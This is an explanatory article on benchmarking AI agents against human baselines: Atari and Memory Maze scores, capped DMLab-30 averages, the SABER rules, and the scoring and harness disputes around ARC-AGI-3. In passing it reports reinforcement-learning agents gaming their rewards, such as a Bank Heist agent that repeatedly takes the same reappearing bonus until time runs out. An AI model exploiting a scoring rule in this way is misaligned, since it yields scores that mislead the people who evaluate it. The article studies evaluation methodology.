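The amateurs played in trials of 15 minutes, three times as long as the tester's episodes. But they played at 20 frames a second, so a trial covered at most 18,000 frames, the same number as five minutes at normal speed. The slower speed gave them more time to think without letting them play more of the game.

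| Game | Tester, normal speed | Amateurs, slowed game | Agent from 2018 | World record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 440 | 613 | 864 |
| H.E.R.O. | 25,763 | 60,000 | 55,887 | 1,000,000 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15,693 | 28,031 | 6,284 | 123,200 |
| Road Runner | 7,845 | 78,655 | 69,524 | 210,200 |
| Seaquest | 20,182 | 52,774 | 50,254 | 294,940 |

Zhang and colleagues report scores for the tester, the amateurs and the agent in 17 games. The agent beats the tester in 13 of them but beats the amateurs in only 7. The agent's scores are the same in both comparisons, so the choice of human baseline alone changes the result in 6 games.

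The slower clock may not explain the whole difference. The amateurs already knew the games, and the display and difficulty may have varied between studies. Baselines recorded at normal speed also differ. Another human average for Seaquest, published in 2016, is 42,055, about twice the tester's. The same people would have to play at both speeds to isolate the effect of the clock.

Which clock to use depends on the claim being tested. People should have time to choose their actions if the claim is that an agent chooses better ones. If the claim is that the agent plays better in real time, the game should keep running while the agent decides, as it does for people.

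### Borrowing human scores from another study

Some testers use human scores from earlier studies instead of measuring people themselves. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents complete ten behavioural experiments in a web browser. No human participants had completed these versions of the experiments. Of the 31 human baselines for accuracy, 24 come from the original studies' data on individual participants, three come from published statistics, and the researchers set the other four themselves.

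They switched off the time limit on each response for the agents, because a slow reply from a model would otherwise have counted as a missed trial. In one task, the agents' median response time was about twelve times that of people. Without this change, the test would largely have measured how fast the models' servers were. But the change also affected the scores, as did other differences between the agents' tasks and the original ones:

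| Task | Mismatch | Likely effect on agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering pairs; cooperation games | Scores reward avoiding timeouts, but agents had no time limit | Too high |
| Recognising images | People saw photographs; agents saw generated patterns that are probably easier to tell apart | Too high |
| Judging the direction of moving dots | People saw the dots move; agents saw one still image per step | Too low |

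Having no time limit raises an agent's accuracy score in CogArena, which scores each accuracy measure from 0 to 1, with 0.5 matching the human average. One measure is timeouts, for which CogArena sets the human average at 5% in the memory task and 2% in the cooperation games. An agent without a time limit never times out, so it always scores above 0.5 on this measure. The accuracy score is the average of four measures in the memory task and five in the games, so timeouts alone add at least 0.125 in the memory task and 0.10 in the games, however poorly the agent performs. For comparison, the agents' mean accuracy score was 0.345.

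With the moving dots, the *harness* (the software that connects a model to the task) sent the models one screenshot at a time. A still image contains no motion, so a low score is no evidence about whether the models could judge motion if they saw it.

Fernandez and colleagues handle several of these problems well. For a task about spotting fraudulent emails, they use only the 99 of 296 original participants whose conditions matched their own. They test whether an agent, like people, responds faster on easy trials than on hard ones, rather than comparing agents' response times directly with people's. They make no claim about how agents compare with people on CogArena itself, and plan to recruit people for the next release.

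The same caution applies to any modified maze. A tester who changes the step limit or the image size needs new human scores, even if the maze looks the same.

### When people can use an AI assistant

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models build other AI agents for business tasks, such as checking invoices or answering bank customers. Two people also attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. They could question the simulated customer, use the same development environment as the models, and get help from Claude Code, a coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8.

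The agent in the comparison ran on Opus 4.8, and "human" here means a person who could also use that model. The comparison therefore shows roughly what a person adds to the model, not how a person would do alone. People drew out 83% of the customer's requirements, compared with 65% for the best model, which suggests that they added something by asking questions. The conditions also differed in that the agent's builds had a three-hour limit, and the agent's average is flattering because it covers only successful builds.

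Whether to allow people an AI assistant depends on the claim. Many people now work with AI tools, so an assisted baseline is appropriate for asking whether an agent could replace the way a job is done today. A claim about human ability needs a baseline of people working without an assistant. In Memory Maze, for example, an assistant that kept track of the layout would remove the need for the ability the test is meant to measure. The most informative design would test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model.

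Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and the system the same access to external tools. But they also recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, and acknowledge that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Equal access is harder to define for a tool built into the system than for paper and pencil.

### Mean, median, best or record

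Srivastava and colleagues publish both human scores for every task, so readers can see how much the choice of statistic matters. The agent averages 0.54 over the seven tasks.

| Human score for each task | Average over seven tasks | Tasks where the agent scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two | 0.49 | 4 (and 1 tie) |
| Average of the two | 0.58 | 3 |
| Higher of the two | 0.66 | 1 |

The agent is ahead overall by the first measure and behind by the others, although no one's performance has changed.

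The mean suits a claim about total output because it counts every target. The median describes a typical person better when a few people score extremely high or low. For the AI GameStore games, *VISTA* uses the median score of the people who played each game as its human reference.

The best score depends heavily on how many people took part. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two people is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10 is 1.54, and the best of 100 is 2.51. A tester can raise this baseline by recruiting more people. Records have the same problem on a much larger scale, and they also depend on the conditions of play. One of Zhang and colleagues' amateurs scored 585,570 in a slowed two-hour game of Seaquest, almost double the official world record.

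Burnell and colleagues would instead report the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. This uses the whole sample and distinguishes "better than half of people" from "better than nearly everyone". They note that beating the highest score in the sample would be a stronger test, but that the uncertainty of that maximum is hard to quantify. Estimating high percentiles also requires many participants, because a random sample of 100 people has only a 63% chance of including anyone from the top 1%.

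Agents and people should normally be compared using the same statistic. Comparing an agent's best run with the average person favours the agent, and comparing its average run with the best person favours people.

### What to report, and what a small sample can support

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, has a short list of what to report about human baselines that would also suit a maze or an arcade game. A report should give the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. It should also describe the testing conditions, the resources participants could use, and any differences from the AI's test. If it summarizes human performance with a statistic that is neither the mean nor the one used for the model, it should briefly justify the choice. If there is no human baseline, it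 should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

For a repeated-goal task, this list should also include the amount of practice, the instructions, the pay, the image size, the speed of play, and the number of people who dropped out or whom the tester excluded.

Even a sample of one person can show that a score is possible under the stated conditions. The Memory Maze player averaged 67.7 targets in the largest maze, so an agent that finds 20 has not reached the limit of the task. One person's results can also show a pattern within an episode, such as speeding up as the maze becomes familiar.

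A few people, chosen at random, can give a rough range for the typical score. The chance that the median of the whole population lies between the lowest and highest scores of n people is

1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹.

If people are sampled at random, the range from the lowest to the highest score has a 50% chance of containing the population median with two people and a 97% chance with six, whatever the shape of the distribution. The range may still be wide, and these percentages don't apply to friends or colleagues of the researchers, who are not a random sample. Testing six people instead of two takes little extra time when the task lasts four minutes. Publishing every person's score for every episode lets other researchers add to the sample later.

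## Putting the score on a human scale

To compare results across different tasks, researchers often rescale raw scores so that random play is 0% and the human baseline is 100%. The result is the *human-normalised score*:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) ÷ (human − random),

where all three values are average scores on the same task. Suppose that in some maze a random policy finds 2 targets, people find 26 and an agent finds 20.

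1. The agent beats random play by 20 − 2 = 18 targets.
2. People beat random play by 26 − 2 = 24 targets.
3. The agent's score is 100 × 18/24 = 75%.

An agent that does worse than random play gets a negative score on the human scale. In the Atari game Skiing, where raw scores are negative, random play averages −16,268 and the human reference is −4,337, so an agent that averages −28,134 gets −99%.

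If people do worse than random play, the formula gives better agents lower percentages. Some papers, including *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026), divide by the absolute value of human − random instead. This ranks agents correctly, but people then score −100%, so 100% no longer means human level.

### When people barely beat random play

Suppose random play scores 10, people average 12 and an agent scores 16. The agent's human-normalised score is 100 × 6/2 = 300%, although it is only four points ahead of people. The result is also very sensitive to the human average. The same agent would get 600% if another group of people had averaged 11, and 150% if they had averaged 14.

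Real games come close to this. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores for Boxing of 0.1 for random play and 12.1 for people, so each point adds more than 8 percentage points. In Atlantis, another Atari game, the human reference is only 31% higher than the random score. A huge percentage in such a game may be due more to the human reference than to the agent, so a report should always include the raw agent, human and random scores as well.

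In Memory Maze, the human average is well above the random score, but it is uncertain. If random play scores about zero, Dreamer (TBTT) scores 126% on the human scale in the smallest maze. Raising or lowering the human average by two standard errors changes this to 112% or 143%, respectively. That range reflects only the variation between one person's episodes.

### Capped scores in DMLab-30

DMLab-30 is a suite of 30 DeepMind Lab tasks, including the goal-location levels, laser tag, foraging for food, and tests borrowed from psychology. Researchers usually summarise an agent's performance on the suite by averaging its *capped scores*, in which any human-normalised score above 100% counts as 100%.

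Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) used the cap in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* because they wanted agents with human-level ability across the whole suite. Without it, an agent could make up for failure on some tasks by using superhuman reaction times to score very highly on a few others.

The goal-location levels show what the cap does. In *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Avila Pires and colleagues (2020) trained an agent using PBL, a method in which the agent predicts a compressed version of what it will see later. The agent's scores are now of historical interest.

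| Level | Human-normalised score | Capped score |
|---|---|---|
| Small goal-location level | 137.7% | 100% |
| Large goal-location level | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Average | 114.2% | 95.35% |

The agent beat people by 38% in the smaller maze but fell short of them in the larger one. Neither 114.2% nor 95.35% shows this on its own. The first makes the agent look better than people at returning to a goal, and the second makes it look slightly worse. Without PBL, the same kind of agent scored 123.6% and 77.0% on the two levels. The uncapped average of those scores, 100.3%, looks like human-level play but describes neither level.

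The cap also determines which improvements affect the capped average. PBL raised the score by about 14 points in each of the two levels, but only the gain in the large level changes that average.

Capping scores at 100% can also bias the average downward when scores are noisy. Suppose an agent is exactly as good as people on every task, but its measured scores are 90% on half of them and 110% on the other half. Its capped average is 95%, because the cap removes only the errors that raise its scores above 100%.

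### Combining many tasks

Scores on a suite of 30 or 57 tasks need to be summarized, and the choice of summary can reverse a ranking. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with 20 tasks. Agent A scores 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on the other eight, while Agent B scores 150% on all 20.

The main ways to combine such scores are:

- The *mean* adds up all the scores and divides by their number.
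- The *median* is the middle score, or the average of the middle two.
- The *interquartile mean* drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest.
- The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall from a target score. A score above the target has a shortfall of zero.

The table applies them to agents A and B, and to the average scores of Guo and colleagues' agent on the 30 DMLab-30 tasks.

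| Summary | Agent A | Agent B | PBL agent, DMLab-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 240% | 150% | 104% |
| Median | 200% | 150% | 95% |
| Interquartile mean | 230% | 150% | 97% |
| Capped mean | 60% | 100% | 81.5% |
| Optimality gap (target 100%) | 40 points | 0 points | 18.5 points |
| Tasks at 100% or more | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 30 |

Agent A wins on the first three measures, although it does no better than random play on eight tasks. The PBL agent is above human level by the mean but below it by every other average, and it scores below people on more than half of the tasks.

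One extreme score can dominate a mean. Guo and colleagues also tested PBL on 57 Atari games, where it scored 5,449% in Atlantis and 0% in Montezuma's Revenge. Atlantis alone adds 96 percentage points to the 57-game mean, so an agent with the same Atlantis score and 0% in every other game would still average close to human level.

The median avoids this problem but ignores most of the results. If the PBL agent had scored 0% on its 14 worst DMLab-30 tasks, its median would be the same. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, points out that developers can also raise a median by tuning their method for the games near the middle. However, the median takes little compute to estimate. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) describes a formula that predicts the 57-game median from only three games.

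The interquartile mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It averages the middle half of the scores, so no single outlier can dominate it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that it needs fewer training runs than the median for a precise result. It therefore suits comparisons between two training methods, but it is poor evidence that an agent is as good as people at everything, because it leaves out the tasks on which the agent did worst.

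The optimality gap does count those tasks. With a target of 100%, it is 100% minus the capped mean if both use the same scores. They often use different ones, because researchers usually calculate the gap from individual training runs, while the DMLab-30 score caps each task's average. If two runs score 60% and 140% on a task, their average is 100% and has no shortfall, but the separate runs have shortfalls of 40 and 0 points, which average 20.

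Some papers also describe the gap loosely. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) calls it the proportion of results that miss the target. For the PBL agent, that proportion would be 53% of tasks, whereas the gap is an average shortfall of 18.5 points.

Puigdomènech and colleagues prefer to look at the hardest tasks, using the 5th percentile of the scores. Their agent, Agent57, scored 116.67% there, while MuZero, which had a higher mean and median, scored 0.03%. This is strong evidence that Agent57 was more general, though the 5th percentile of 57 games depends on only about three of them.

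A *performance profile* keeps more of the information by plotting the share of tasks on which the agent exceeds each possible score. The PBL agent exceeds 50% on 26 of the 30 tasks, 100% on 14 and 150% on 7. A table of every task's score is better still, and 30 rows can fit in an appendix.

A report should give an interval for whichever summary it uses. The 2021 paper on the interquartile mean recommends a bootstrap that resamples training runs separately within each task, but warns that the intervals are too narrow with only three runs. The bootstrap keeps the tasks and the human scores fixed, so the interval doesn't cover uncertainty about either.

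### Playing for five minutes or thirty

A human-normalised score is a fair comparison only if the person and the agent had the same amount of time. The human player in the smallest Memory Maze found 26.4 targets in 1,000 steps. An agent half as fast would find about 13 in that time, but about 53 in 4,000 steps. Dividing 53 by 26.4 would give the agent a score of about 200%, even though it is half as fast as the person.

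Atari researchers have made comparisons of this kind, because some stop each game after 5 minutes and others after 30. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) measured how much the time limit matters by training Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, and recording its scores under three limits.

| Game | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit |
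|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 173 | 173 | 173 |
| Seaquest | 12,282 | 20,670 | 20,670 |
| Enduro | 370 | 2,333 | 6,044 |
| Atlantis | 129,392 | 858,765 | Game never ended |

The professional tester of 2015 averaged 20,182 in Seaquest, in episodes of at most five minutes. Rainbow's score is 61% of human level if it also gets five minutes, and 102% if it gets thirty. The agent is the same in both cases. (Its Seaquest scores also varied a great deal between training runs, so neither figure is precise.)

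Dividing each score by the playing time would not fix the comparison, because scores do not always rise in proportion to time. When Rainbow had six times as long to play, its score rose by a factor of 6.6 in Atlantis, where it never dies, and by a factor of 1.7 in Seaquest. Its score did not rise at all in Breakout, where it had already lost all its lives. The only reliable solution is to give the agent and the person the same time limit.

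A time limit can also create a ceiling effect. Toromanoff and colleagues note that several agents had almost identical scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because they all survived the full 30 minutes. The limit makes some errors easy to spot, too. The best published Atlantis score, 2,311,815, is one they think is almost certainly wrong because no agent could score that much in 30 minutes.

### The SABER rules

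Toromanoff and colleagues proposed a standard set of rules, SABER, which applies in both training and testing:

- At each step there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action. Atari games are otherwise completely predictable, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of moves.
- An episode ends when the game is over, and the agent gets no signal when it loses a single life.
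- The agent can choose from all 18 actions on the console, including those with no effect in the current game.
- Researchers report the average of 100 consecutive training episodes at fixed points in training, not the score of the best agent they found.
- There is no time limit, apart from a practical one of 100 hours, but the episode ends if the agent goes five minutes without a reward.

SABER also replaces the usual human reference with the world record, so 100% means matching the best registered score. The researchers found records for 58 of their 61 games.

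The first three rules alone make a large difference. With 30-minute episodes, Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.20% of the record. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it under these rules, the median was 2.61%. This drop of 1.6 percentage points is about as large as Rainbow's improvement over DQN, the 2015 agent that started this line of work.

The next table shows the effect of the time limit on Rainbow and on Rainbow-IQN, their improved version.

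| Time limit | Rainbow: median | Rainbow: mean | Rainbow-IQN: median | Rainbow-IQN: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

Their main argument for removing the limit is that people set the records over several hours of play. An agent that has to stop after 30 minutes could not reach many of them, however well it played.

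Fan disagrees and recommends 30 minutes. A limit rewards agents that score quickly, and without one, some games never end because the agent keeps repeating the same actions. SABER's five-minute rule stops an agent that is stuck, but not one that keeps collecting a small reward. Toromanoff and colleagues themselves found such loops, for example in Bank Heist, where the agent learned to take the same reappearing bonus until time ran out.

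Games that never end cause a further problem because their scores have no upper limit. SABER counts the score in each of these games as 200% of the record. For Rainbow, the games were Atlantis and Defender, which account for about 90% of the rise in its mean score when the 30-minute time limit is removed.

The 200% that Rainbow got for surviving, rather than for scoring, looks especially generous in Defender. Rainbow had 18,525 points after 5 minutes and 30,976 after 30, against a record of 6,010,500. At the pace it kept between those two times, it would have had about 3 million points after 100 hours, half the record. Giving every player the same long but finite time limit would avoid rewarding survival in this way.

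### An average player or the world record

Changing the human reference changes the result even more than changing the clock. On a scale where random play is 0% and the usual human reference is 100%, Rainbow's 173 points in Breakout come to 591%, but they come to 20% when the world record is set as 100% instead.

Toromanoff and colleagues argue that the usual human reference is far too low to justify calling an agent "superhuman". On the usual scale, the world records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. The median supports their argument well, but the mean is much less informative because more than three quarters of it comes from Video Pinball, where the usual human reference is only 12% above random play.

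Later agents did far better on both scales but did not close the gap. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (Fan and Xiao, 2022) introduced an agent with a mean of 9,620% and a median of 1,146% on the usual scale. It beat the human world record in 22 of the 57 games, but a person had done better in the other 35. Fan and Xiao concluded that truly superhuman Atari agents were still a long way off.

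Averages on the record scale need the same care as averages on the usual scale. Fan gives this agent a mean of 154% of the world record, although it scored below the record in most games. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that no agent has averaged 80% of the records, and gives 76.67% for LBC. The two statements are compatible because LBC's figure uses SABER, which caps each game's score at 200%, while Fan's average has no cap.

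There are also good reasons to compare agents with an average player. Puigdomènech and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent does well enough on a wide enough range of tasks, and they defined "well enough" as representative human performance. Agent57 was the first agent to pass that standard in all 57 games. Most people are far from a world record in any game, so an agent can score low on the record scale and still play as well as an ordinary person.

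Records depend on how many people have tried, and they don't all measure the same thing. Toromanoff and colleagues had to estimate a few of them because the register gave a playing time or a distance instead of a score. In Pong, the record is the maximum of 21 points, so it measures the limit of the game rather than the limit of human skill.

The choice of human reference score should depend on the claim being made. An average player's score is the right reference for claiming that an agent can do what people ordinarily do, and a record is the right one for claiming that it plays better than anyone. Since the reference scores are already published, reporting both takes almost no extra work.

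### How recent papers use these scores

The human-normalised score is still standard for Atari games. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (October 2026) treats 100% as human-level and anything higher as superhuman. It adds a separate score for the main goals in each game's manual, because an agent can earn many points through behaviour that no person would choose. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) uses "human-level" for matching the average human score and "superhuman" only for beating the best human score.

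Papers now often give several summaries. *ANO* (2026) reports the interquartile mean, mean and median over five training runs. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) average over 26 Atari games, give a bootstrap interval, and describe their Atari score as the return divided by the human score. If they did not subtract the random score first, the agent in the earlier example would get 16/12, or 133%, instead of 300%, and random play would get 83%.

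The reference scores get less attention. Recent papers mostly copy them from older ones and don't always label them the same way. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* calls its human scores professional, while Toromanoff and colleagues call the same numbers a beginner baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reuses the original human scores for altered games, though it acknowledges that measuring people again would be correct.

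Reference scores can also change when one paper copies them from another. *Improving Weak World Models* credits its reference scores to the 2015 study, but for Seaquest it uses 42,055 instead of the professional tester's average. With that figure, Rainbow's 30-minute score is 49% of human level instead of 102%.

*ANO* takes its reference scores for three games from another paper. For Elevator Action, they are 0 for random play and 3,000 for people. Toromanoff and colleagues measured random play at 4,387, which would be 146% of human level on this scale. They used different rules, which may explain part of the gap. Testers who run a random policy under their own rules will notice such a problem before publishing the percentage.

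## Scoring actions per goal against people: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released in March 2026 to test how efficiently AI systems learn something new. Each game has a fixed set of levels, which serve as the goals. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player takes to complete each level, whereas Memory Maze counts the goals reached in a fixed time. The score compares the action count with the number of actions people needed when they first played the same game.

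According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game shows the player a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but isn't told the rules or the aim. The first level works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The game waits for each action, so quick reactions don't help. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It tests commercial models on another 55, the "semi-private" set, and keeps the last 55 for a competition.

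### From action counts to a percentage

For each level that an agent completes,

level score = (human actions ÷ agent actions)².

If the human reference is 10 actions and the agent uses 20, the agent scores (10/20)² = 25%. Comparing rates would give 50%, since an agent that takes twice as long per goal reaches half as many goals in a fixed time. The designers thought 50% was too generous for a wasteful solution. Squaring also means that trying moves blindly scores almost nothing, because an agent that uses ten times as many actions as the human gets only 1%.

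ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the remaining rules:

- A level score cannot exceed 115%, however few actions the agent uses.
- The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, with the level number as the weight, so level 4 counts four times as much as level 1.
- The game score cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. An agent that completes four levels out of five can get at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15 = 66.7%.
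- The final score is the average over all games.

Suppose an agent completes the first four levels of a five-level game.

| Level (= weight) | Human actions | Agent actions | Plain ratio | Level score | Weight × level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 80% | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 50% | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 0% | 0 |

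Its game score is 4.42/15, or 29.5%. With plain ratios it would be 42.7%.

As a side effect, squaring favours uneven play. If the human reference is 10 actions on each of two equally weighted levels, two agents that both use 40 actions in total can score very differently. An agent that uses 10 on one level and 30 on the other averages 56%, while an agent that uses 20 on each averages 25%.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time before each one. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the human reference. The *ARC-AGI-3* report calls the effect on scores negligible, which is true for the level itself because the agent could have earned at most 4% there. But the agent also never reaches the later levels, which count for more.

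### The human study

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. (The technical report gives 486.) Each session lasted 90 minutes, and people got through about nine games on average. They had one attempt at each game and had not seen any of the games before. ARC Prize paid them about $130 for coming and $5 for every game they solved. It gave them the same information it gave the models and did not tell them the games were a test for AI.

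People earned the bonus for finishing, regardless of how many actions they used. Some participants restarted a level to find a shorter solution, but most had little reason to. If ARC Prize had also paid for short solutions, the human reference would probably have been lower, and so would every AI score. Nobody tells the models how ARC Prize will score them, so they have no incentive to save actions either.

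People could also play for at most 30 minutes with no cap on actions, whereas models have a cap on actions but no time limit. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people skipped rapidly from game to game and counted only attempts of more than 30 actions, so the remaining group looks somewhat more capable than the full group would.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize's central claim is that people can solve 100% of the games. By this it means that, for each game, at least two people from a panel of about ten completed every level, so a typical person might not solve them all. ARC Prize has published results for 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) were complete solutions. In 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players finished. All ten players solved the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35.

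The developers revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people could solve, so the claim is also true by construction. It is still useful because it shows that people can solve the games without special training.

ARC Prize sets the human reference for each level by ranking the people who completed it from fewest actions to most and taking the upper median, which is third place out of four or five. In the game sp80, for example, 12 people played and two finished the last level. The reference for that level is the action count of whichever of the two used more actions, and the other ten people have no effect on it. References for the last levels, which have the largest weights, are based on the fewest people.

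For these reasons, an average player scores well below 100%. Suppose three people complete a level in 8, 10 and 20 actions. The reference is 10, so they score 115%, 100% and 25%, an average of 80%, and people who never finish would lower the average further. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published replays that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had a reason to want a low figure, because the post argues that the test had understated its models' abilities, but anyone can check the estimate against the replays.

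At the launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* objected that the headline comparison of "humans 100%" with "AI below 1%" used two different scales. The first number is the share of games that somebody solved, while the second measures efficiency. ARC Prize has since clarified that its claim about humans means at least two people solved each game. This answers the objection only if people who quote the two numbers also include the explanation.

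### A looser reference and a higher cap

At launch, ARC-AGI-3 used the second-best player on each level as the reference and capped each level's score at 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules in April 2026, after people and programs had submitted nearly a million scorecards on the public games.

ARC-AGI-3 moved its reference from second place to the upper median to reduce the effect of luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could judge it, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution. Someone who guessed right set a reference that an equally good but unlucky player could not match. The change makes no difference on a level that only two or three people completed, because the upper median is still second place. With ten finishers, the reference moves from second place to sixth.

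ARC Prize raised the cap because one weak level lowered strong players' scores too much. A player could beat the reference by a wide margin on every other level and still score below 100%. Under the new cap, strong levels can make up for a weak one. In a five-level game, an agent that scores 115% on the first four levels can use about 20% more actions than the reference on the last and still score 100%. ARC Prize says that a score of 100% means matching the median person on every level, but this is no longer strictly true.

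The cap also differs between the documents. The equation in the technical report limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the report's text and the scoring documentation give 115%. With the 132% cap, the same agent could use 68% more actions on the last level.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the next models. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their runs and found that the models often noticed what an action did without working out the rule behind it. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It made no progress on the second level, which depended on the real rule. The first of seven levels carries 1/28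 of the weight, so this lucky success earned a game score of only 2.04%.

Around the start of June, Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard prompt changed at the same time and explicitly invited the model to carry notes from one turn to the next. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000, so part of the later rise may come from the prompt.

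Scores then climbed quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% two weeks later at its "high" reasoning setting, the only one there was time to test. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. GPT-6.2 reached 100.00% in November.

The test still separates weaker models. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October, scored 2.82%. The test has little room left to measure improvement in the strongest models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the foundation plans to launch a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027.

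Scores were lower in the competition on the fully private games, where teams entered purpose-built systems that can run offline. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to results released on 4 December. The runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), reports a gap of 1.40 points between the two teams. Each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points, so a single game could have reversed the order.

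### What a model keeps between moves

The biggest dispute about ARC-AGI-3 concerns the harness. ARC Prize at first ran every model through the same plain harness, with a short prompt and no tools, because it worried that a harness written for these games would measure the ingenuity of its developers instead of the model's. In one of its trials, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game and left it at 0% in another. ARC Prize took this as proof that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But ARC Prize also says the harness's developers worked on three other games, so the trial looks more like evidence that such harnesses carry over to some unseen games but not others.

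OpenAI objected in July that the plain harness was handicapping its model. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also deleted the oldest messages. Even at one character per cell, a frame takes 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 frames, while some levels take people 50 actions.

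OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, this time keeping its reasoning and using *compaction*, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's official 30.2%, which comes from the harder semi-private games. In the plain harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

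François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that a harness built for the benchmark is still not allowed, but general settings that every customer can use are fair. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he finds this acceptable as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had proposed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for both at several levels of reasoning effort:

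| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost, to the nearest $100 | Adapter cost, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. When both are measured at "high" effort, the gap grows from 37 points to 45. Effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scores 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. If that setting leaves little hidden reasoning to preserve, much of the adapter's benefit must come from keeping a usable record of the game.

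Constantin also corrects a widely shared comparison from the launch, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score used the adapter, while Sol's used the Standard harness. When both use the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

The harness can even change which model comes first. The Standard scores for the three newer models below are from Faisal.

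| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, and Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points without it. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness behind Fable's 97.7%, but it must be the adapter if Fable's Standard score is 81.2%.
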